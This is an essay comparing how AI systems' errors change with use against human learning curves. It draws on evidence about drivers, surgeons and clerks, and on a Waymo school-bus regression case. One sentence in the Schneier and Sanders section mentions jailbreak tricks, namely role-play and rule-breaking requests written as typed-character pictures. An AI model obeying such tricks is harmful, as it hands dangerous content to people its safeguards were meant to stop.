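# Whether AI Errors Shrink with Experience the Way Novice Human Errors Do

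## What it means for an AI system to gain experience

People make many errors in their first weeks at a new job and fewer after some months of practice. Psychologists plot error rate or completion time against the amount of practice and call the graph a learning curve. Employers plan for this decline in errors by checking a new bookkeeper's entries line by line in the first month and only sampling them by the sixth.

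Companies that sell AI systems now invite their customers to plan the same way. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses run what the company calls AI coworkers. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AI coworkers need the same things firms give new staff, such as onboarding and feedback, and that to be useful over time they must "learn from experience, just like people do". On its product page, OpenAI describes the platform as "designed to improve with experience".

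Whether an AI system's errors fall with experience depends on what "experience" means. The word can refer to at least four things, which differ in what changes inside the system, how long the change lasts, and who has to act for it to happen.

### The parts of the system

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, numbers that "define a model's behavior", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training. A computer runs examples through the model, compares the output with what the developer wanted, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

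The developer then freezes the result and ships it as a release. The weights stay the same until the next release, so a model that has processed ten million invoices has the same weights as when it processed the first. This is the most obvious difference from a bookkeeper, whose brain changes slightly with each working day.

The context is the text available to the model while it works: its instructions, the documents it is working with, the user's messages and its own earlier output. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to open files or enter payments, instead of answering once.

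Suppose an agent reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in a firm's ledger. On Monday it processes a British supplier's invoice dated 03/04/2026 and enters the date as 4 March. The supplier meant 3 April, and a clerk notices and types a correction. On Tuesday the supplier sends the same invoice again. Does the agent get the date right this time?

### Four things called experience

If a clerk corrects a model's ledger entry on Monday and keeps the session open, the model probably won't repeat the error. Its weights have not changed, but the correction is still in its context, and the model uses that context to compute its next entry. Sometimes the clerk doesn't need to type a correction, because error messages from the ledger software also enter the context. Learning from earlier steps in the same task can be fast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel,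 who hosts a podcast about AI, describes writing essays with a model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most work.) The model's suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs, but after Patel rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

An AI system can lose some of what it learned in a session before the session ends. When a long session no longer fits in the context, the software replaces the older text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

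If the clerk closes the session on Monday evening, Tuesday's session starts from nothing unless something carries the correction over, usually a text file in current products. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two kinds: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections. The software loads both when a session opens. The weights stay fixed here too, and only the file changes. For the correction to last, the clerk or the model must write down that this supplier puts the day first, the software must load that line on Tuesday, and the model must follow it.

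The last step can fail. Anthropic tells users that the model treats these files as context, not as enforced settings, that it follows them less well when they are longer than about 200 lines, and that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. To block an action regardless of the model's output, users have to install a separate check. The same documentation advises adding a line when Claude "makes the same mistake a second time". This is sensible advice, but it leaves the learning to the user, who has to notice the repeated mistake and write the correction.

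The correction may also reach the developer, who gathers records of what users did, turns them into training examples, adjusts the weights and ships a new release. This changes the model itself, for every customer. The clerk cannot make this happen, because the developer decides whether to use the data, which corrections count as good examples and when the release goes out, and one correction is rarely enough. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, points to Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. It learns one thing, which edits users accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. Patel knew of no product that learned different things for different users in this way. Training on pooled data is likely to lose a lesson as specific as a rule about one British supplier.

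Retraining is also harder to reverse than note-taking. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator can delete a document that holds harmful information, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once training has encoded it in the weights.

Finally, the developer may train a new model with more data and computing power, and the vendor may switch the assistant over to it on Monday night. The assistant may well read Tuesday's invoice correctly, but the new model would have entered 3 April even without the clerk's correction. The clerk will naturally suppose that the correction worked. The new model may also get wrong some things that the old one got right, which engineers call a regression. The human equivalent is a firm that replaces its bookkeeper every year with a better-trained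 one. OpenAI's GPT-6 is far more capable than its GPT-3, but it is a separately trained model, not a copy of GPT-3 that improved with practice.

In the Frontier announcement, OpenAI mostly promises experience in the form of notes. It writes that the agents "build memories", which become context for later work, and that evaluation tools show managers and agents what is working. The models themselves improve less directly, through engineers who work alongside the customer's teams and report to OpenAI's researchers on how the models need to change.

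### Kinds of error

What happened on Monday matters as well. A slip is a right intention badly carried out: the assistant applies the day-first rule and then enters 13 April instead of 3 April. A mistake is a wrong intention or plan, such as applying the American month-first convention to a British invoice. (Software has intentions only in a loose sense, but the difference between a wrong rule and a botched execution carries over well enough.)

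A random error appears on some attempts at a task and not on others. Models usually choose each word partly by chance, so a model can read the same invoice correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of situation does. An assistant that reads dates month-first would make one on nearly every British invoice dated from the first to the twelfth of a month. After the twelfth, the date can be read only one way, so the fault would stay hidden for more than half of each month, and a manager who checked the latest entries on the 28th might wrongly conclude that the assistant had improved.

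If Monday's error was random, Tuesday's entry may be correct even though nothing has changed. One success after one correction is therefore poor evidence of learning. To tell whether the correction helped, the clerk would have to run the invoice many times with it and many times without it, which almost no office does.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant marks a hundred dates as 90% certain, about ninety of them are correct. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a purchase-order number that appears nowhere on the invoice.

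### What to expect from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for their work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), take the most hopeful view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Models have learned mostly from human writing, but Silver and Sutton argue that the best of it is running out and that it cannot contain discoveries no human has made. They conclude that further progress needs data that improves as the agent improves, which the agent can get by interacting with its environment.

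Silver and Sutton do not think the chatbots of 2025 worked like this. They write that little or no information typically passes from one episode to the next, which rules out adaptation over time. Their future agents would live in "streams" of experience lasting years. Rewards would come from the consequences of an action rather than a rater's opinion of it beforehand, so the invoice assistant would learn from whether the supplier's statement agreed with the ledger. In a footnote, they allow the adaptation to happen in either the weights or the context.

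Their leading example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. This is impressive evidence that practice can remove errors. But AlphaProof's practice took place in its developer's training run, where a checker graded every attempt. An accounts office has no such checker and cannot run the same payment a million times. Silver and Sutton concede something similar when they write that earlier reinforcement-learning agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, though they expect the next generation to do so.

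Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. "All learning is continual," he said in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He called catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old abilities as new training overwrites its weights, "totally curable".

Patel's 2025 essay draws on the more than one hundred hours he spent using existing models to build small tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten on tasks such as tidying transcripts, but their failure to improve bothered him more than the score. He argued that people are useful because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work, whereas users of a model are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". He compared writing better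 instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never held the instrument. He kept a human for the transcripts, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on this, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that in his own use, once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "it's done". Patel's and Mowshowitz's reports can both be true, because a model with fixed weights will probably keep succeeding at a task it already does well, but there is no reason to expect it to improve at one it only half manages. However, neither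 man measured anything, and Patel's hundred hours on one podcast are limited evidence for a claim about white-collar work.

By June 2026, Patel was raising the best objection to his own view. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold six months of work in its context without any change to its weights. Part of his answer is that context takes up far more memory. He calculates that for Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the context takes up 320 kilobytes per token (a word or piece of a word), while training leaves about 0.075 bits in the weights per token of training text, a 35-million-fold difference. Storing that much detail lets the model learn quickly in context, but the memory required becomes very large as the context grows.

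Patel would rather move the lessons into the model's weights. One method, on-policy self-distillation, trains a model to make the same predictions without a session's text as it makes with that text in its context. Patel suggested that by the end of 2027, an agent might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up, after which the underlying model would learn from that week's work. He complained that until then, the 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing that goes to serving users does nothing to improve the model.

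His forecast has changed a great deal since then. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI systems will soon automate AI research. In his latest statement, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November 2026, Patel (2026) still said that missing learning abilities hold the models back at work, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He expects the remedy to come from better models produced by automated research, rather than from today's models improving on the job.

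In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) focus more on where AI systems err than on how often. They argue that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. They say that language models make errors scattered across subjects without such warning, and express the same confidence when they are absurdly wrong as when they are right. In the terms above, the models are badly calibrated and their errors look random.

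If that is correct, it undermines the way supervisors judge a newcomer. A clerk who sees a bookkeeper make mistakes with foreign dates learns to check foreign dates. Seeing the assistant make the same mistakes would do little to help the clerk decide what to check next, and a month without date errors would be little evidence that the assistant handles tax codes correctly. Double-entry bookkeeping, which Schneier and Sanders list among the safeguards against human error, would still catch some of the assistant's errors. For the rest, they suggest methods that would exhaust a person's patience, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers.

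They also concede that some AI errors resemble human ones. Models give different answers when the wording of a question changes, but so do people in opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people tend to say whatever comes to mind first, and some models, like some readers, lose track in the middle of a long document. Many of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on people, though no person would give out bomb-making instructions because the request was written as a picture made of typed characters.

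The essay supports its claim about scatter with examples and doesn't count how errors fall across subjects. An error that looks random to a clerk may be systematic, as the errors with British dates were, with a trigger that nobody has spotted. Schneier and Sanders also rely on everyday observation for their view that human errors cluster and that people admit the limits of their knowledge. The essay dates from January 2025, and a press release for the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that "have become less common". A drop in false statements would not by itself answer Schneier and Sanders's complaint that nothing distinguishes the false statements from the true ones.

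## How human errors change with practice

About a century of measurement supports the expectation that a new bookkeeper will improve. Most of it concerns speed, which is easier to measure than error. Psychologists timed each attempt at tasks such as tracing a star visible only in a mirror, and repeatedly found that gains were large at first and then shrank. The psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman reported in 1959 that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, over millions of cigars, and leveled off only as they neared the minimum cycle time of their machines.

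### The law of practice

Textbooks usually describe this pattern with the power law of practice:

E(n) = A + B·n^(−a)

E(n) is the error rate, or the time taken, on the nth attempt. A is the part that practice never removes, like the cycle time of the cigar machine. B is the part that practice can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly it does so. Every doubling of n multiplies the removable part by 2^(−a). If a is 0.4, that factor is about 0.76, so each doubling removes about 24% of what remains of that part, and none of A. Each doubling takes twice as many attempts as the one before, so someone who has made 1,000 attempts needs another 1,000 to remove the next 24%.

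The main rival is an exponential curve:

E(n) = A + B·e^(−c(n−1))

Here every single attempt removes the same fraction of the removable error that remains, however many attempts came before.

Suppose a new bookkeeper gets 20% of invoices wrong at the start, and that 2% will always go wrong because the suppliers' scans are illegible. Then A is 2 and B is 18. With a at 0.4 and c at 0.02 (both invented for the example), the two formulas give these error rates:

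| Invoice | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10th | 9.2% | 17.0% |
| 100th | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 1,000th | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 10,000th | 2.5% | 2.0% |

At the hundredth invoice, the two bookkeepers are hard to tell apart. By the thousandth, the one whose errors fall exponentially has nothing left to learn, while the one whose errors follow a power law could still eliminate more than a third of their remaining errors. So the choice of formula matters to anyone who hopes that further use will bring improvement.

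For decades most psychologists chose the power law. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged it in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They argued that the evidence for it came from averages over many learners, so they analyzed 7,910 individual learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging had biased the results toward the power law.

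When each learner's errors fall exponentially, the group average can still look like a power law because people learn at different rates. The fast learners produce most of the early drop in the average and then have few errors left to eliminate, so the later part of the curve mostly reflects the slow learners. The average therefore flattens out more than any single exponential would. If each learner's errors fall as e^(−cn) with the amount of practice n, and the rates c follow a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve) with shape k and scale θ, the average is exactly (1 + θn)^(−k). That is a power law apart from the added 1, though no learner in the group follows it.

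A group's average error rate can also fall gradually when none of its members improve gradually. For example, a hundred clerks might misread every ambiguous British date until someone explains the day-first rule, and then get every date right. If the explanation reaches a tenth of the remaining clerks each day, the office's error rate falls along a smooth curve, even though each clerk improves all at once. The office's curve would therefore be a poor forecast of any one clerk's progress.

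The exponential may not be the best formula either. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues point out that both formulas assume the rate of improvement falls steadily from the first attempt, which is sometimes clearly not the case. For most of the kinds of task they examined, the best description was a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly and then speeds up, so a lack of improvement in the first week is weak evidence that someone will never learn.

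### Crashes in the first months of driving

One person usually makes too few serious errors to plot a curve, so researchers have to pool data from thousands of people and accept the averaging problem. Car crashes are a well-documented example. In *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics During the Early Months* (2011), Foss, Martell and colleagues used North Carolina's records of 629,144 people who got a license to drive alone at 16 or 17, and examined 256,975 crashes these drivers had within three years of getting that license.

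The monthly rate peaked at 23.2 crashes per thousand drivers in the second month and had fallen to 9.7 by the thirty-sixth, a drop of 58%. A power law with an exponent of 0.273 fitted the decline closely, which means about 17% fewer crashes for each doubling of months on the road. The same formula gave 19% for Victoria in Australia. (Foss and colleagues left out the constant A. That does little harm over three years, but nobody should extend the curve to a future without crashes.)

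The overall rate combines kinds of crash that decline by very different amounts. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *In-Vehicle Cameras Capture First Months of Solo Driving* (2011), three errors accounted for 57% of the first-month crashes in which the teenager was at least partly responsible: failing to yield, inattention and failing to reduce speed. By the thirty-sixth month, crashes from failing to yield had fallen by 81%, those from inattention by 68%, and those from failing to reduce speed by 52%.

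| What happened | First month, per 1,000 drivers | 36th month | Fall per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to yield | 4.61 | 0.88 | 29% |
| Was turning left | 3.88 | 0.87 | 27% |
| Overcorrected | 1.15 | 0.30 | 27% |
| All crashes | 22.79 | 9.66 | 17% |
| Rear-end collision | 5.54 | 3.09 | poor fit to a learning curve |
| Driver had used alcohol | 0.06 | 0.25 | rose |
| Hit an animal | 0.14 | 0.40 | rose |

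The errors that fell fast seem to come from what a beginner doesn't yet know, such as how big a gap a left turn needs. Foss and colleagues borrow a distinction between "cluelessness" and carelessness, and suggest that practice cures the first. Crashes from speeding also fell along a clean learning curve, which is surprising if teenagers speed because they feel invincible. Rear-end collisions, however, rose for the first two months and then declined in roughly a straight line. Some of these were the other driver's fault, but crashes from following too closely showed a similar pattern, and the researchers suspect that some of the teenagers knew they should leave more room and didn't.

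The two rising lines probably reflect changes in teenagers' habits rather than a loss of driving skill. Older teenagers drink more, and they seem to drive more at the times and places where deer are about. They also drive more overall (in a national survey, 19-year-olds drove 117% more than 16-year-olds), so the improvement per mile was probably larger than the monthly figures show. When a person's workload is shrinking, a monthly count of errors overstates their improvement.

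All of these beginners had already held a learner's license for at least twelve months, which let them drive only with an experienced adult in the car. A separate small study in the state estimated that learners practiced about 90 minutes a week. Yet crash rates jump when teenagers start to drive alone, and the long decline begins only then. The researchers think the later learning is probably mostly about self-regulation, because teenagers cannot learn to regulate themselves, or to manage a car full of friends, with a parent present. Crash reports can't show whether this is right, because the police arrive afterward and have to infer what the driver was thinking. But crashes also rose slightly in the seventh month, just when the state lifted its limits on night driving and young passengers, perhaps because six months of driving under those limits had not prepared the drivers for the new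 conditions.

### A surgeon's first thirty operations

The early laparoscopic surgeons were beginners at the technique, but many were already experienced at open surgery. In the late 1980s they began to remove gallbladders through small incisions, using a camera and long instruments. They worked from a flat picture and never touched the tissue with their hands. One of the worst errors they could make was to damage the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

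Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 surgeons who performed 8,839 of these operations. Thirteen of the surgeons caused 15 bile duct injuries, 90% of which occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Using a statistical model, Moore and Bennett estimated that the risk of injury was 1.7% in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17% in the fiftieth. If that tenfold fall followed a power law with no floor, each doubling of experience would cut the risk by about a third, roughly twice the reduction for novice drivers.

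Fifteen injuries is a small sample for fitting a curve. The curve could also fall without anyone learning, if surgeons who had injured a patient stopped performing the operation and left later cases to luckier or more skillful colleagues. However, Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a chapter of a US government review of patient safety, cites a Belgian survey that also found a lower injury rate with experience, 1.3% for surgeons with fewer than 50 previous cases and 0.35% after that.

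Surgeons who had done more than a hundred of these operations still injured bile ducts, and Gibbs and Auerbach infer that something beyond the learning curve accounts for many of the errors. They cite analyses that attribute these errors to the difficulty of seeing and interpreting the anatomy through the equipment. In the formula, these errors are part of A. A better camera or a different technique might reduce them, but more practice with the same equipment probably won't.

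The surgeons' earlier experience also helped less than one might expect. In one study, attending surgeons had about the same rate of adverse events with the new method as chief residents, even though the residents had far less operating experience and more complex patients. Skill with one laparoscopic operation did not carry over to the next, either. Surgeons who already knew the basic techniques still needed about 25 to 30 cases to become proficient at a laparoscopic operation for acid reflux.

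Supervision seems to have worked better for surgeons than for teenage drivers. A Japanese study compared two groups of eight surgeons. The first group's training included ten supervised operations, while the second group had only two observed sessions. Over the following 21 months, the first group reported major complications in 0.5% of cases and the second in 2%. The study was small and relied on the surgeons' own answers to a questionnaire. Supervision may help more in surgery because a supervised gallbladder operation is the same task as an unsupervised one, whereas driving with a parent may differ from driving alone.

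### How the mix of errors shifts

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, proposed in the 1980s that people control their actions in three ways. Skill-based actions are almost automatic, as when a practiced bookkeeper types figures without looking at the keys. In rule-based work, people recognize a situation and apply a rule they have learned, as when the bookkeeper sees an invoice from a certain supplier and knows that its dates put the day before the month. When no rule fits, people have to reason from their understanding of how things work. Rasmussen called this knowledge-based control, and it is slow and tiring and often goes wrong.

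The psychologist James Reason based his classification of errors in *Human Error* (1990) on this scheme. Slips and lapses both occur at the skill-based level. Slips, such as typing 13 for 3, are failures of attention. Lapses are failures of memory, as when the phone rings and the bookkeeper forgets that she has already posted the invoice and posts it again. Mistakes occur at the other two levels. She may apply a good rule in the wrong place, for example by reading dates from the British supplier's American subsidiary day-first, or reason badly about a tax arrangement she has never seen. Reason put violations, in which people knowingly break a rule, in a separate category. Some of the tailgating in North Carolina was probably a violation in this sense, which would help explain why it didn't fall like the rest.

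With practice, work moves from the knowledge-based level toward the skill-based one. A beginner processing invoices has to think about nearly every one and makes mistakes through ignorance. A veteran has seen nearly every kind, so she rarely makes those mistakes, but she still makes slips, and her habits expose her to some errors that a beginner can't make. In these errors, which Reason called "strong-but-wrong", a familiar routine takes over when the situation calls for something else. For example, someone who has driven home many times may mean to stop at the pharmacy but drive straight home out of habit.

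Practice may change the kinds of error people make more than it changes the total. Some evidence comes from office work. In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992) observed 174 clerical workers at 12 companies during their normal work. They measured expertise by how long clerks had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how much of each day they spent at the computer. Experts made fewer knowledge errors than novices but did not make fewer errors of other kinds, and they spent less time dealing with their errors.

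*Error handling in office work with computers*, a German study by Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, found that clerks spent about 10% of their computer time handling errors, so reducing that time is worthwhile. The slips that experts still make may also be easier to deal with than the mistakes they no longer make. People often notice a slip at once because the result isn't what they intended. A mistake produces the intended result, so they may not find out that it was wrong until, for example, a supplier complains.

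Prümper and colleagues measured expertise in three ways, which gave different results. Experts may also get harder work than novices or do more of it in an hour, and either would hide some improvement. Even so, when a manager says that a new bookkeeper has stopped making errors, this may be partly because the bookkeeper now catches them before the manager does. The rate at which people make errors and the rate at which errors get past them can change differently with practice.

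### When experience does not help

Doctors in training show the usual pattern. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 internal medicine trainees at 11 Japanese teaching hospitals on written cases. The quality of their answers rose quickly with the number of patients they had seen, up to the first 100 or 200, and then the improvement tapered off.

After training, it is less clear that experience reduces errors. In *Systematic Review*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) collected studies that related a doctor's age or years in practice to knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of 62 evaluations, performance got worse with experience on every outcome measured, and in another 13 it got worse on some. Only two found any improvement without a later decline. Medical knowledge declined with experience in all twelve studies that measured it. In the strongest study of patient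 outcomes, which covered 39,007 people hospitalized with heart attacks, mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated.

Medicine had changed during these doctors' careers, so their skills had not necessarily declined. In one survey, doctors under 40 were less likely than older doctors to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors find it easier to add a technique that fits what they already know than to make other kinds of change. They also warn that the gap may partly reflect how each generation trained, so today's young doctors may not fall behind in the same way.

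Later work gives some support to that caution. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered research published from 2004 to 2020 and had quite different results. Of 63 evaluations, 43% favored experience at least in part, 35% found no association, and 22% found a negative one. The benefit was clearest for safety, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while some evidence suggested that patients in non-surgical care did better with younger doctors. The second finding rests on only three studies, and all seventeen studies in the review had at least a moderate risk of bias, so the review is a poor basis for choosing a doctor by age.

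*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers a plausible explanation for why experience might serve surgeons better than physicians. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions under which experience produces intuitions worth trusting. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person can see reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person needs a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without these conditions, people may still grow more confident, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

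Some errors are easier to notice than others. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel often sees blood within seconds, but a physician who prescribes a useless drug after a heart attack sees most patients recover, as they would have without the drug. This difference may explain part of the driving data. A driver who misjudges a left turn hears a horn or narrowly avoids a crash, but a driver can follow too closely every day for a year and arrive safely each time.

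People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand without washing between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. They also note that one person can be expert in some parts of a job and not in others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well, so even a bookkeeper with thirty good years of experience may not have learned to recognize a forged invoice.

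### A checklist for other learners

Anyone who expects errors to fall with use, whether the user has hired a person or bought a machine, can check for the conditions that make novices improve:

1. The learner who made the error is the one who does the work next time, and still has whatever the error taught.
2. Similar situations come round again, and the right response to them stays the same for long enough to be worth learning.
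3. News of an error arrives soon and makes clear which action caused it.
4. The error comes from missing knowledge or a wrong rule. Slips are more stubborn, and faults in the equipment stay until someone changes the equipment.
5. Practice takes place under the conditions of the real work. A year beside a parent did not make teenagers safe alone, and years of open surgery did not make surgeons safe with a camera.
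6. The learner gets better at catching errors as well as at avoiding them.
7. When the right answer changes, someone makes sure that the learner drops the old one.

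## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Between August 2025 and March 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. "The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026). The rule should be easy for a self-driving car to learn, and a human novice would have very good conditions for learning it. Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule doesn't change, and the buses run every school day. Cameras on Austin's buses also film drivers who pass anyway, and notices of these errors are sent by mail.

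A robotaxi's software doesn't change when the car gets a ticket. What people call fleet learning depends on Waymo's engineers. Someone has to notice the error, the engineers have to find its cause and change the software, and the company has to test the new release and load it onto the cars. Thousands of cars then have the correction, including those that never encountered a school bus. A harmful change spreads through the fleet in the same way, which is how much of the trouble with school buses began.

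### A fault that came with an update

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. After the incident reached the news, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that much driving, officials thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

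Austin's school district found Waymo cars passing its stopped buses as soon as it checked its own footage. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Atlanta incident prompted the review, and none of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem. The district had been mailing tickets to Waymo as the registered owner of the cars, and Pickford told the Tribune that the company paid every one on time. Waymo had therefore received feedback about the violations, though perhaps only the people who pay its bills saw it.

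Waymo gave its explanation in December in a recall report filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For some time, the software had included features to keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles" such as city buses and school buses. These features caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until the release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

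This was a regression, and it shows why regressions are hard to foresee. Waymo's engineers could change how the cars behaved around school buses without editing any instruction about them, because the old features now received different predictions. Software companies try to catch such faults by testing each new release in situations that earlier releases handled correctly. Waymo did not explain in the recall report why its tests missed this one.

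Human learners rarely lose one skill while improving another. A bookkeeper who finds a better way to code expenses doesn't suddenly forget how to read a British date. The fault in Waymo's vehicles appeared after more than 100 million miles of driving, and the company estimated that every recalled vehicle had it.

The regression probably doesn't account for all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by then. The recall report therefore leaves at least seven unexplained. The district's count also began in August, before most cars had the new release.

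Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about thirty years, doubts the explanation for another reason. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so it can't have stopped correctly and then changed course. He speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network handles most of the steps from camera input to steering. He had predicted that this approach would improve ordinary driving but make unusual cases harder to correct. Waymo has not confirmed such a move, and the mix of behavior in the videos would also fit an older weakness in recognizing the buses' signals that the new release made worse.

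### The November fix and the violations after it

Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it on the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses, a second committee decided to call the correction a recall. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, mostly as a formal record, since the cars already had the new software.

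Waymo finished updating its cars eight weeks after the first incident it traced to the fault. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. A person who gets a ticket can start driving better the next morning. Correcting a fleet takes longer, but the correction, if it works, improves the driving of all 3,067 cars instead of one person.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place, but the district at first thought they had not worked. Its lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counting five violations since that letter, including one while a student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

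Those five violations are weaker evidence about the fix than the district supposed. The 19 videos were recorded between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may therefore have had the old software. Waymo had evidently reassured the district too early, but that is a separate failing from a fix that doesn't work.

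The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours recording the buses' light patterns. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the staff had done whatever Waymo asked, but that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward. Fox 7 Austin's report on worried parents listed violations on 11, 13 and 19 December. The recording session was a sensible way to gather experience of something the fleet handled badly, but the footage can't improve the cars' driving until engineers use it in a new software release.

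The next violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo came to a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus while the Waymo asked a remote assistant, an employee who helps the cars with unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went past. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. A car behind followed it, so six vehicles had passed the bus.

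The software did better here than five human drivers until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. More driving alone would not correct that kind of error. Waymo could instead train its assistants differently, show them better video, or make the cars wait regardless of the answer. But the car's question suggests that it also had trouble recognizing the bus's signals, and the fault in the recall report would not explain that trouble.

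### Did the violations become rarer?

Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* put the total at 24 after the January incident. The Tribune reported 25 tickets in early March, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* described one more incident, on 25 March. Laid out by date, the Austin figures look like this:

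| Period | Recorded violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 15 November 2025 to 12 January 2026 | 5 | 0.6 |
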